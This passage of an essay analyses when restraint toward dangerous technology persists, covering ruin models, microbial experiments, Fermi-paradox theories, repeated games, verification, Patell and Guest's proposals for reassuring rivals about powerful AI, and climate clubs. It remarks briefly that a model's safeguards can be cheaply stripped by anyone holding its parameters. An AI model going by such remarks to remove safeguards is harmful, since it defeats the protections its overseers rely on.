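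| Number after 200 years (start = 1) | 7.4 | 148 |
| Chance that a lineage with one colony eventually dies out | 80% | 17% |

If the two lineages start with the same number of colonies, the restrained one has 82% of all colonies after a century and 95% after two. The last row uses the standard result that, in populations of this kind, a lineage with a single colony has a d/b chance of dying out. Having more colonies lowers that chance, to 11% for a reckless lineage with ten.

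The result depends on rates that nobody knows for any real technology. If reckless colonies lasted 40 years on average instead of 25, the two lineages would grow equally fast. A third lineage might use the technology with precautions. If these lowered its founding rate to 4.5% and its ruin rate to 1%, it would grow at 3.5% a year and overtake both. Ruin therefore favours restraint only where precautions cannot make the technology safe enough without lowering the founding rate too much.

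### Local and shared ruin

The example assumes local ruin, a catastrophe that destroys only the actor that caused it, such as an explosion at a weapons plant. Shared ruin, such as an engineered pandemic that killed everybody, would destroy actors that restrained themselves along with those that adopted the technology, so it would favor neither. This is why a disaster caused by an unsafe team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model does not leave safe teams to take its place.

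When reckless actors risk destroying everyone, restraint can be a disadvantage. Suppose there are ten powers, and each one that uses a technology has a 0.5% chance per year of destroying the world. If all ten use it, the world has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If nine give it up, the chance rises to 61%. The tenth power shares in this added safety and also keeps whatever wealth or military strength the technology brings, so if the world survives, it will have gained on the other nine.

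Many disasters fall between these extremes. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 did most of its damage in Soviet territory, but fallout also reached farms in Wales. Suppose that each reckless colony that collapses has a probability p of destroying a restrained colony too. If the two kinds are equally numerous, restrained colonies now grow at 2.5% − 4%·p a year. At p = 37.5% this equals the reckless growth rate of 1%. Above that level, reckless colonies gain share, which raises the rate at which restrained colonies are destroyed. If restrained colonies start with a two-to-one majority, they can withstand a p of up to 75%. Spillover helps restrained colonies if it falls mainly on other reckless colonies.

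### Who gets there first, and who moves in afterwards

Reckless actors may also destroy themselves too late to help anyone who held back. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) use the !Kung San, a foraging people of the Kalahari, as an example of intelligent people who did not expand exponentially. They suggest that fast expanders may burn out and leave slower societies behind. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) replies that Western civilisation did not burn out before colonising much of the Earth, partly at the expense of such peoples. Wiley argues that, if anything, this suggests that selection favours expansion.

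The arithmetic supports Wiley when the danger takes time to build up. If reckless colonies in the example faced no risk of ruin for the first 50 years, they would grow 12-fold while restrained colonies grew 3.5-fold, giving the reckless 78% of all colonies. They could then conquer the rest before their first disaster. Even slow conquest could cancel the restrained lineage's advantage. With equal numbers and the original ruin rates, the reckless would need to capture only 0.75% of the restrained colonies a year, because each capture subtracts from one side and adds to the other.

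After a collapse, somebody usually takes over what is left. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (Jackson and Criado-Perez, 2024) describes how Cyrus of Persia reorganised Babylon's administration to strengthen his own rule after the city fell in 539 BC, and how various "barbarian" kingdoms divided the resources of the Western Roman Empire. These successors were not known for refusing powerful technologies, and dangerous technology did not bring down Babylon or Rome, so the examples show only that a fallen society's land and resources do not automatically go to its most cautious neighbour.

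Resettlement can still favour restraint in a crowded region. If colonists can settle only in ruined places, founding slows for everyone as the region fills up, and the lineage with the lowest ratio of ruin to founding wins. In the example, restrained colonies can hold their numbers steady with only a sixth of the places empty. At that level of crowding, the reckless lineage adds 0.8% a year in new colonies and loses 4% to ruin. But this holds only if settlers from both lineages are equally likely to reach each empty place. If reckless colonies are close together, the settlers nearest to a ruined one will usually be reckless too.

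Restrained colonies can also adopt the technology later. If 0.5% of them do so each year, self-destruction never eliminates the reckless colonies, and their share settles at a third.

### Viruses that use up their hosts

Researchers can watch this kind of selection in microbes, which go through many generations in a few weeks. In microbes such as viruses, restraint means only using some resource more slowly and involves no choice.

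In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues reported an experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that infects and kills it. They spread both across large networks of small, separate populations. In some networks migrants could move only between neighbouring populations, while in others they could go anywhere. Without any migration, a virus that had killed all the bacteria around it would have died out.

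Two kinds of virus evolved. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when they competed for the same bacteria, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had the bacteria to themselves. Prudent viruses came to dominate when migration was local, and rapacious ones when it was wide. In *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010) found that rapacious viruses entered and left their hosts quickly and soon wiped them out. Mutations in a single gene were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive.

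Limited mixing matters because it directs more of the harm from overuse to the descendants of the viruses that caused it. A rapacious virus outcompetes prudent ones in any population it enters and then kills the bacteria it depends on. Under local migration, its descendants can reach only nearby populations, many of which rapacious viruses have also emptied. Under wide migration, they can reach bacteria that prudent viruses have left alive. *Are parasites “prudent” in space?* (Lion and Boots, 2010) reports the same effect in a theoretical model, where a virus that spreads faster has fewer uninfected hosts near it. This disadvantage disappears when the population is fully mixed.

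### Bacteria that play rock, paper, scissors

In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* (2011), Nahum, Harding and Kerr used three strains of *E. coli*, each of which beats one of the others. A producer strain kills a sensitive strain with toxins. The sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer because making toxins slows growth even more.

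If the resistant strain grows faster, it displaces the producers. The producers keep the sensitive strain in check, so that competitor of the resistant strain then spreads. Within a patch, a fast-growing resistant mutant outcompetes its slower relatives, but a patch full of such mutants is more likely to die out.

The researchers grew the three strains together in networks of 192 wells. Every 12 hours they transferred a small sample from each well to fresh food, and each well had a one-in-three chance of also receiving bacteria from another. In one version, these immigrants came from one of the four adjoining wells, and in a second they came from any well. In a third, the resistant strain grew alone and migrated only between adjoining wells. The researchers ran five networks of each version for 36 transfers, or 18 days. They then took eight resistant samples from every network and grew each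 in competition with the original resistant strain.

| Network | Competitive ability of the resistant strain at the end |
|---|---|
| All three strains, local migration | Lowest |
| All three strains, wide migration | Significantly higher |
| Resistant strain alone, local migration | Significantly higher |

Both local migration and the other two strains were therefore necessary for restraint. Barriers between patches could also explain it more simply, because they slow the spread of any useful mutation. Nahum and colleagues tested this in a computer simulation by giving a resistant strain the same scattered patches but removing the link between fast growth and the death of a patch. After 100 cycles, the barriers alone accounted for part of the effect, but growth was still faster than in the full community. By 400 cycles, growth was as fast as in simulations in which the researchers shuffled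 the resistant patches around. The death of fast-growing patches was therefore an important part of the explanation.

Juul, Sneppen and Mathiesen (2012), in *Clonal selection prevents tragedy of the commons when neighbors compete*, simulated a similar contest between three species on a grid. Species 1 overgrows species 2, which overgrows species 3, which overgrows species 1. If v1, v2 and v3 are their growth rates, their shares of the grid are roughly in the proportions:

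p1 : p2 : p3 = v2 : v3 : v1

Each species' share depends on how fast its victim grows. When only species 1 and 2 could evolve faster growth, species 2 dwindled because its victim, species 3, stayed slow. After species 2 died out, species 3 overran species 1 and took the whole grid without speeding up. This is the clearest case of a restrained actor winning because its rivals escalated. But when all three could evolve at the same rate, their growth rates rose exponentially and none won. Juul and colleagues also found that thorough mixing led to a race to extinction.

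Separation can also favour the more destructive type. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) divided viruses among small wells of another bacterium. Some strains killed their hosts in about 29 minutes and others in about 37. Where bacteria were scarce, the fast killers won, whether or not they shared a well with slow ones. Slower killers did better only where bacteria were more plentiful and each well began with a single strain. The fast killers spread less well to new hosts, so in a sense they too used up their hosts slowly. Because the experiment began with strains that already combined fast killing with poor spread, it shows only that this result is possible, not that it is typical.

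Societies differ from these microbes in ways that could help or hurt restraint. People can foresee a disaster and agree to avoid it, but they can also copy a reckless neighbour within a few years, so societies are less separate than bacteria in adjoining wells. The experiments also had dozens of populations, so many could fail while others carried on. The world has only a handful of major powers, which means few separate trials, and a disaster can easily spread because trade, travel and long-range missiles link them.

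### Civilisations that burn out

A catastrophe that affects everyone on one planet is still local on the scale of the galaxy. If many planets are inhabited, reckless civilisations might destroy themselves while careful ones survive. Several writers have used this idea to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen signs of other civilisations although there has been ample time for one to fill the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite estimates that filling it would take between 1 million and 100 million years, and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old.

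The astronomers William Newman and Carl Sagan calculated in 1981 that if civilisations stop colonising within 3 million years, we should not expect any to have colonised the Earth. The physicist Frank Tipler thought the absence of visitors meant there were no other civilisations. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2019), Sagan and Newman defended their assumptions in 1983, including the assumption that only well-populated planets send out settlers.

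Sagan also expected aggressive species to wipe themselves out. In a passage from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which Stafforini quotes in *fermi paradox*, Sagan imagines civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while less prudent ones perish. A critic in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* complains that Sagan wanted intelligent life to be common and so needed to explain why we have not detected any. That motive would not make his view false, but he had no examples of civilisations that had destroyed themselves.

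Wright and colleagues accept that a civilisation might destroy itself, but only while it can still destroy all its colonies. Once it has settled several stars, a disaster at one ruins only that settlement, and the growth-minus-ruin condition applies. A reckless civilisation therefore only has to survive a fairly short dangerous period before then. Distance also limits war between colonies, since attackers crossing the galaxy would meet defenders with technology millions of years newer.

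Haqq-Misra and Baum base their argument on limited resources rather than aggression. A planet receives sunlight at a constant rate, so no society can increase its use of the planet's resources exponentially forever. They suggest that civilisations either switch to slower growth or collapse. Easter Island is one of their examples of collapse, but geneticists who studied ancient islanders' DNA reported in 2024 that they had found no sign of a collapse there. Slower-growing civilisations also do not have to exercise technological restraint, because they may have starships and use them less often.

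Wiley objects that even if unsustainable growth eliminates some civilisations before they leave their home planets, the others should still have colonised the galaxy. A civilisation that had learned to live within its planet's limits would be well placed to do so.

### Collapse or deliberate slowing

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research on cities. Wages, patents and total energy use all rise faster than population, roughly as N^β with β around 1.2. Putting this into an equation for growth gives:

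dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

N is population, Y0 sets how much people produce, E is the resources needed to add a person, and R is the resources needed to support one. When β is above 1, a city that is already growing would reach an infinite population in finite time, much like output in Davidson's hyperbolic example. Since this is impossible, the city must either collapse or find an innovation that restarts the growth curve.

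As a population N grows, the time available for each innovation shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(β − 1). At β = 1.2, a population 32 times as large has half as much time. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city, which will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them. It would then collapse, or "burn out", unless it had already chosen to put stability ahead of growth, a choice they call a "homeostatic awakening". A civilisation would have to notice the danger early enough to work out how to change course.

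The small-scale precedents cited are the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, and the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. All came from agreements or political decisions, and none required the reckless countries to destroy themselves first.

The prediction of collapse is the weakest step. Growth could slow gradually as it ran into limits, without anyone planning it. Jackson and Criado-Perez also doubt that patterns found in cities apply to whole civilisations, because a civilisation can learn from the mistakes of one city or country in time to protect the rest. The pattern also varies between cities. In India, crime rises more slowly than population, with β at about 0.87. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis.

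Even if reckless civilisations do burn out, this would not favour cautious countries within a civilisation, because the whole planet would collapse together. Survivors might build another civilisation that burned out in the same way. Across many planets, however, long-lived civilisations could become the majority without competing with the others. Suppose that civilisations appear at a steady rate, that 99% of them last 10,000 years, and that 1% slow down and last 10 million. About 91% of the civilisations existing at any given time would then be ones that had slowed down or would go on to do so.

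### Why an empty sky proves little

An empty sky fits the theory that reckless civilisations destroy themselves and the theory that there were never any others equally well. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to civilisations being extremely rare, a 10% chance to expanding ones always collapsing or slowing down, and a 30% chance to successful expansion being common. Under the first two theories an empty sky is nearly certain, and under the third it has a 1% chance. Seeing an empty sky should then raise this person's probability of collapse or slowing from 10% to only about 14%. The probability of rarity rises to about 85%, which is still six times as high.

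The galaxy would also look uncolonised whether civilisations collapsed or deliberately slowed their growth, and only the latter would involve anything like restraint. Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that this observation makes it somewhat more likely that humanity needs to grow more slowly, but does not prove it.

We also do not know that other civilisations are absent. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that alien probes between 1 and 10 metres across could be in the asteroid belt unnoticed. According to Wong and Bartlett, civilisations close to burnout may be the easiest to detect because they alter their planets so much, while stable ones could be almost invisible. Astronomers might therefore find several reckless civilisations and no careful ones, even if most civilisations were careful.

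## Restraint among rivals with no dominant enforcer

Powers that fear a technology can agree not to use it, instead of waiting for its users to destroy themselves. If they all keep the agreement, none of them falls behind by holding back. But in a multipolar order no higher authority will punish a power that breaks the agreement, so each power needs its own reasons to keep it and grounds for expecting that the others will too.

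How hard it is for rivals to maintain restraint depends on what each could gain by cheating. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares two games. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters eat best if they all stay at their posts and catch a stag. A hunter leaves to chase a rabbit only if he fears that another will leave first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, although both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. If countries want a weapon only because a rival might build it, they are in a stag hunt, and reassurance may be enough. A technology that would let its only user dominate the rest creates a prisoner's dilemma.

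Officials may not even consider joint restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persia-Afghanistan border. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway there, but left out the possibility that neither would.

### The threshold for cooperation

Suppose two powers choose every year whether to hold back or adopt a technology. Each receives one of four payoffs:

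| Payoff | When a power receives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | It adopts while the other holds back | 5 |
| R (reward) | Both hold back | 3 |
| P (punishment) | Both adopt | 1 |
| S (sucker's payoff) | It holds back while the other adopts | 0 |

If they choose only once, adopting pays better whatever the other does. If they choose again every year, each can threaten permanent retaliation, which means holding back until the other adopts and then adopting for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now. A power that keeps the agreement gets R every year, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A power that breaks it gets T once and P every year afterwards, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if:

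δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the technology is worth much more to a sole user, so that T is 20, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

δ depends on patience and on how likely the rivalry is to continue. In *Repeated Games*, a teaching text that uses the same payoffs for two firms bidding for projects, δ is the chance that another project will come up. The firms then expect to bid 1/(1 − δ) times, which is twice at a threshold of 0.5 and between nine and ten times at 0.89.

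The threat of permanent retaliation does not deter adoption if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both players adopt in it. Since they will both adopt in the last round anyway, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning leads them to adopt from the start, as the university handout *Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains. If governments all expected AGI to settle their rivalry in a particular year, the threat of later retaliation would fail to deter them for the same reason.

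A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain, because two powers that expect each other to adopt will both adopt. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, notes that the usual threshold is one of several that researchers use to predict cooperation. Another allows for doubt about the other side. Suppose a power thinks its rival is as likely to adopt from the start as to follow the strategy of permanent retaliation. Holding back is then the better choice only if δ is at least 1 − (R − P)/(T − S). This threshold is 0.6 with the payoffs in the table, but 0.87 if holding back alone is disastrous enough to make S −10.

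Jervis thinks fear of this outcome is the main cause of arms races. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. American officials disagreed mainly about S when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Some opposed the programme because they thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while those in favour expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first.

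Uncertainty about a rival's patience causes similar trouble. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) gives the conditions under which full cooperation is still possible when neither player knows the other's discount factor (δ). A patient government may break an agreement it would prefer to keep because it suspects its rival cares only about the next election or the next war.

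With many actors, cooperation also depends on how many of them reciprocate. In *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kangas (2023) models a large population in which some players copy their partner's last move and others always defect. Cooperation spreads only if the share of reciprocators is above a tipping point, which a standard calculation puts at about 14% with the payoffs in the table and δ at 0.8. Kangas finds that heavier penalties for defectors bring diminishing returns. In this example, reducing the temptation payoff by 1 lowers the tipping point to 12.5%, but reducing it by 10 lowers the tipping point only to about 6%.

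### When one breach ends the game

Permanent retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose that a breach has a probability q of giving the cheater a lasting victory, after which it receives T every year. The condition for cooperation becomes:

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 5, no amount of patience is enough once q is above 50%. If T is 20, the limit is about 10%. When q is 100%, a single breach always ends the game, so the threat of retaliation has no deterrent effect.

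Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that AGI, which they call powerful AI, could make it harder for states to hold one another to their promises, which they usually do through repeated dealings. Powerful AI might give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. That country would have much less to fear from breaking its promises.

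Secrecy weakens the threat in another way, by letting the cheater collect T for longer. If a breach stays hidden for L years, the threshold becomes the original one raised to the power 1/L:

| Years before discovery | Required δ if T = 5 | Required δ if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Dasdan (2025) concludes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that cooperation requires patient rivals who interact endlessly and can see each other's actions, and that AI development lacks these conditions. The paper's evidence includes the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which each side went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But the two countries were already fighting and had little cooperation left to lose, so their behaviour is weak evidence about rivals at peace.

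### Verification, deterrence and defence

Verification exposes cheating sooner. Jervis argues that inspection can reassure states that would cooperate if they expected others to, though it cannot guarantee that a peaceful government will stay peaceful. Breaking a large bargain into small steps also helps, because each side risks little at any one step and can stop if the other cheats.

Mutual restraint is much easier when weapons are slow to build and hard to hide. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Under these terms, Japan could not expect to win far from home, and the United States would have found it hard to attack Japan. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, so neither side had to fear a sudden breach. The arrangement lasted until Japan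 withdrew at the end of 1936, which gave the United States five years' warning before Pearl Harbor.

AI is harder to inspect because a rival would have to know both that the systems it can see are harmless and that no others exist. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. A harmless model might not stay harmless, because anyone with access to its parameters can cheaply remove its safeguards.

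Deterrence works by threatening an attacker with unacceptable damage, so it doesn't depend on finding every breach. The threat can rely on weapons quite different from the technology that the restraining actor has given up. American nuclear weapons, for example, limited what the Soviet Union could gain from its secret biological weapons. Jervis considers defence against nuclear weapons impossible but finds that mutual deterrence has much the same effect as a strong defence. As long as each side can retaliate after an attack, neither has to match every increase in the other's forces. In 1978 the United States spent less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack.

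Nuclear deterrence protects a country from conquest but not from a shrinking share of the world economy, since nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's growth rate. It would also fail if AI let one side destroy or disable the other's nuclear forces. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make this possible, because reducing the expected retaliation to a level the attacker could tolerate would be technically very demanding.

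The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend. When defence takes few resources, a country can fall behind in technology and still be too hard to conquer. Jervis separately asks whether striking first gives an advantage. In 1914 European leaders believed it did and rushed to attack, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the armies had understood this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead.

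A partial shift towards defence can leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one. In the middle of the range, states need expensive arsenals to prevent attacks, and the wars that still happen are large. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

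The balance can also change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a program with N security flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds and repairs D, and the attacker can use any it found that the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is A(N − D)/N. With ten flaws, the attacker can use 1.6 on average if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. Ground invasions follow a similar pattern. As both sides add troops, the attacker is at first better able to break through gaps in the defender's line, until the defender has enough troops to fill them.

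This is encouraging for rivals that both use the technology, but much less so for an actor that restrains itself. If the attacker uses AI to find all ten flaws and the defender, who has refused AI, finds only two, the attacker can exploit the other eight. A country that wants to avoid AI weapons may therefore still need AI to repair its software.

The four supports fail in different circumstances:

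| Support | If a breach is hidden | If a breach is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of permanent retaliation | Fails until someone discovers the breach | Fails if the breach is decisive before others respond |
| Verification | Fails if inspectors miss the breach | May give warning too late |
| Deterrence | Holds while retaliatory forces could survive an attack | Fails if the breach can disable those forces |
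| Cheap defence | Holds against the kinds of attack it was built for | Holds if the defences are already in place |

### Reassuring rivals about powerful AI

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could prevent such a war by convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this restraint, although the United States would still build the AI and give up only that use of it.

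They see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Intentions can also change, because a new president may not share the old one's aims and power may change what leaders want.

In the model, a government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. Dominating the rival is worth V to an aggressive government. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is enough to make it keep the promise if the penalty is at least V. Accepting a loss in advance, whatever happens later, does not show that a government is restrained. An aggressive government would accept the same loss, since it has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war.

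The rival must also consider the chance p that a restrained government will turn aggressive. If war now would do the rival harm c and domination later would do it harm B, it has reason to wait only if p is at most c/B. For example, if domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival has reason to attack once it puts p above 10%.

Some of the proposals need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more oversight of covert action, secret weapons programmes and first strikes. These measures would make breaking a promise more awkward, but a dominant country could reverse them. Some could also alarm rivals by suggesting that new AI weapons are on the way.

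The more speculative proposals would impose material costs or physical limits:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But the United States might take them back by force, or have become too rich to miss them.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and either side might try to fool their sensors.
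- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. A false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States might build new systems without the trigger.

AI systems that always refused to help dominate other countries would be a stronger guarantee, but developers cannot yet make any refusal fully reliable. Every later system the AI helped build would also have to refuse. Even then, a well-behaved AI doing ordinary scientific research could produce the knowledge needed for a new weapon.

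Patell and Guest conclude that credible reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to abuse it. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which rivals doubt one or both. Reassurance then only has to make waiting look better than war, and perhaps only until the rivals catch up. That seems reasonable, but it means that weaker reassurance measures work best when the danger is smallest.

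### Ao and Wu's model of AI that cannot defect

Restrictions built into an AI could also make its users more trustworthy to one another. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who use AI agents to deal with strangers. Each person chooses between a constrained AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one that can also defect. Pairs of strangers then meet at random, see each other's choice of AI, and play a prisoner's dilemma once.

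Some people are selfish and care only about the payoffs. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used above and an extra benefit of 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, which is more than the 5 they would get by exploiting a partner. But they want to cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences, so without the AI, everyone defects if conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population.

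The constrained AI solves this problem. A conditional cooperator who meets someone using it knows that the other side will cooperate, and cooperates in return. But a selfish person knows the same thing and defects. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. Their formulas give these results:

| Conditional cooperators' share of the population | Share of everyone using the constrained AI | Conditional cooperators' average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
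|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first both types earn more than 1, the payoff when everyone defects. But selfish people gain more, so conditional cooperators become rarer and fewer people want the constrained AI. When conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, nobody uses the AI and everyone defects. Both types then earn the same, so the decline stops. Without the AI, a population that started with 40% conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

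Here the AI is valuable because of its constraint, but the constraint loses because its benefits go disproportionately to people who don't accept it. This differs from the simpler argument that constraints lose because they rule out profitable actions.

In one of the three variations Ao and Wu test, people can only sometimes see which AI a stranger uses. The constraint then attracts less cooperation, so people abandon it sooner and more conditional cooperators survive. If people can see the AI half the time, conditional cooperators decline to a third of the population instead of a sixth.

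In another, the constraint sometimes fails and leaves the user free to defect. Rare failures make the constrained AI slightly more attractive, because users keep their reputation for cooperating and occasionally escape the obligation. The decline therefore goes further, stopping at about 15.5% with a 10% failure rate.

The most important variation lets people refuse to deal with each other. Suppose both sides get 0.5 if either refuses. In one equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing strategy alone), everyone uses the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people go along because they earn 3 by cooperating and only 0.5 if everyone shuns them. They then earn the same as conditional cooperators, so selection against conditional cooperators ends and the constrained AI survives.

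Refusal does not guarantee this outcome, because people might still accept every partner, and then the original decline continues. If only conditional cooperators use the constrained AI and refuse everyone else, selfish people earn more by dealing with one another when that group is between a twelfth and a sixth of the population. Above a sixth, a selfish person would do better to join the group. Conditional cooperators do not earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium, so refusal can stop their decline but not reverse it.

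The model is theoretical and leaves out repeated dealings, which might discourage exploitation. It also assumes that people can recognise a constrained AI. Ao and Wu note that one emerging standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol, requires an AI agent to publish its identity, provider and capabilities, but this information does not certify what the agent cannot do.

States can use refusal against only some threats. A country can refuse to trade or share research with a rival, which could make adopting the technology unprofitable if the rival needs those dealings. Invasions and engineered pandemics do not require the target's cooperation, so refusal can supplement deterrence and defence but cannot replace them.

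### Conditions for stable restraint

Together, these models and cases suggest that equals can keep restraining themselves without a dominant enforcer if:

- each expects the rivalry to continue and values its future enough to give up a short-term gain;
- the others can detect a breach and respond before it becomes decisive;
- a power that keeps the agreement can survive the first breach, through deterrence, defence or an adequate substitute for the technology;
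- a power that breaks the agreement cannot go on profiting from those that keep it;
- the commitment can outlast the leaders who made it.

Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, as deterrence can when inspection is unreliable.

Detection and response are likely to be the hardest conditions to meet for AGI. Suppose that inspectors take a year to find a secret project and the other powers need two more years to build an equivalent. If the project doubles the cheater's output every year, the cheater's economy will have grown eightfold by then. Under an agreement on AGI, inspectors would therefore have to catch a breach while the cheater was still assembling chips and power supplies, or the other powers would need defences that work against a much larger rival.

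## Coalitions that impose restraint on outsiders

Countries that agree to give up a technology can keep their promises to one another and still lose ground to a country that never joined the agreement. They can try to prevent this by refusing to trade with outsiders that use the technology, withholding the materials needed to build it, paying outsiders to go without it, or destroying their equipment.

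Trade penalties and payments work if they outweigh what the outsider gains from the technology. Let V be that gain, L the outsider's loss if the whole world stopped trading with it, c the coalition's share of its trade, and B the payment on offer, with V, L and B all measured per year. The outsider does better to join if:

cL + B > V

Suppose the technology adds 3% to a country's income and losing all its trade would cost it 10%. A coalition that accounts for 20% of the country's trade cannot persuade it to join by threatening to cut off that trade, but one that accounts for 40% can. If the coalition also pays the country 2% of its income, a trade share of just over 10% is enough. But if the technology adds 12%, trade penalties alone will fail even if every other country takes part.

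### Nordhaus's climate club

The clearest formal model of such a coalition comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) starts from the fact that a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. In a simple version of the model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. If the damage is $25 a ton and there are ten equal countries, each charges $2.50.

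Voluntary agreements on carbon prices hardly improve on what countries would do alone. As more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what each would choose for itself, so each has more to gain by leaving. If all countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable.

Members of Nordhaus's proposed club keep their carbon price at or above an agreed level and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. In one example, the other rich countries have joined at $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off if the tariff were 4%. With the tariff in place, a United States that joined would avoid paying it and would collect it from the remaining outsiders.

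The full model divides the world into 15 regions and tests four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joins when the tariff is zero.

| Agreed carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $50 | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Most regions stay out, and even a 10% tariff does not bring in all of them |

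The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the penalty for staying out does not. At medium tariffs, so many regions leave the $100 club that it produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 club. A coalition may therefore achieve less by demanding a large sacrifice than by demanding a moderate one.

Small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. His model also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage becomes unlimited. A technology that could destroy or dominate the world after a single breach is more like such a threshold than like ordinary warming.

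### Three historical coalitions

| | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear non-proliferation | Suppression of the slave trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pressure on outsiders | Trade bans, and money for poorer countries | Export controls, sanctions and sometimes force | Naval patrols, bribes and threats |
| Did the enforcers keep what they forbade? | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Every UN member had joined by 2009 | Nine countries have nuclear weapons | The Atlantic trade ended after 60 years |

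The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, stopped selling to them in 1993, and then banned imports of refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. A country that met the limits without joining could apply to keep trading. From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund that covered poorer members' extra costs of complying, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards.

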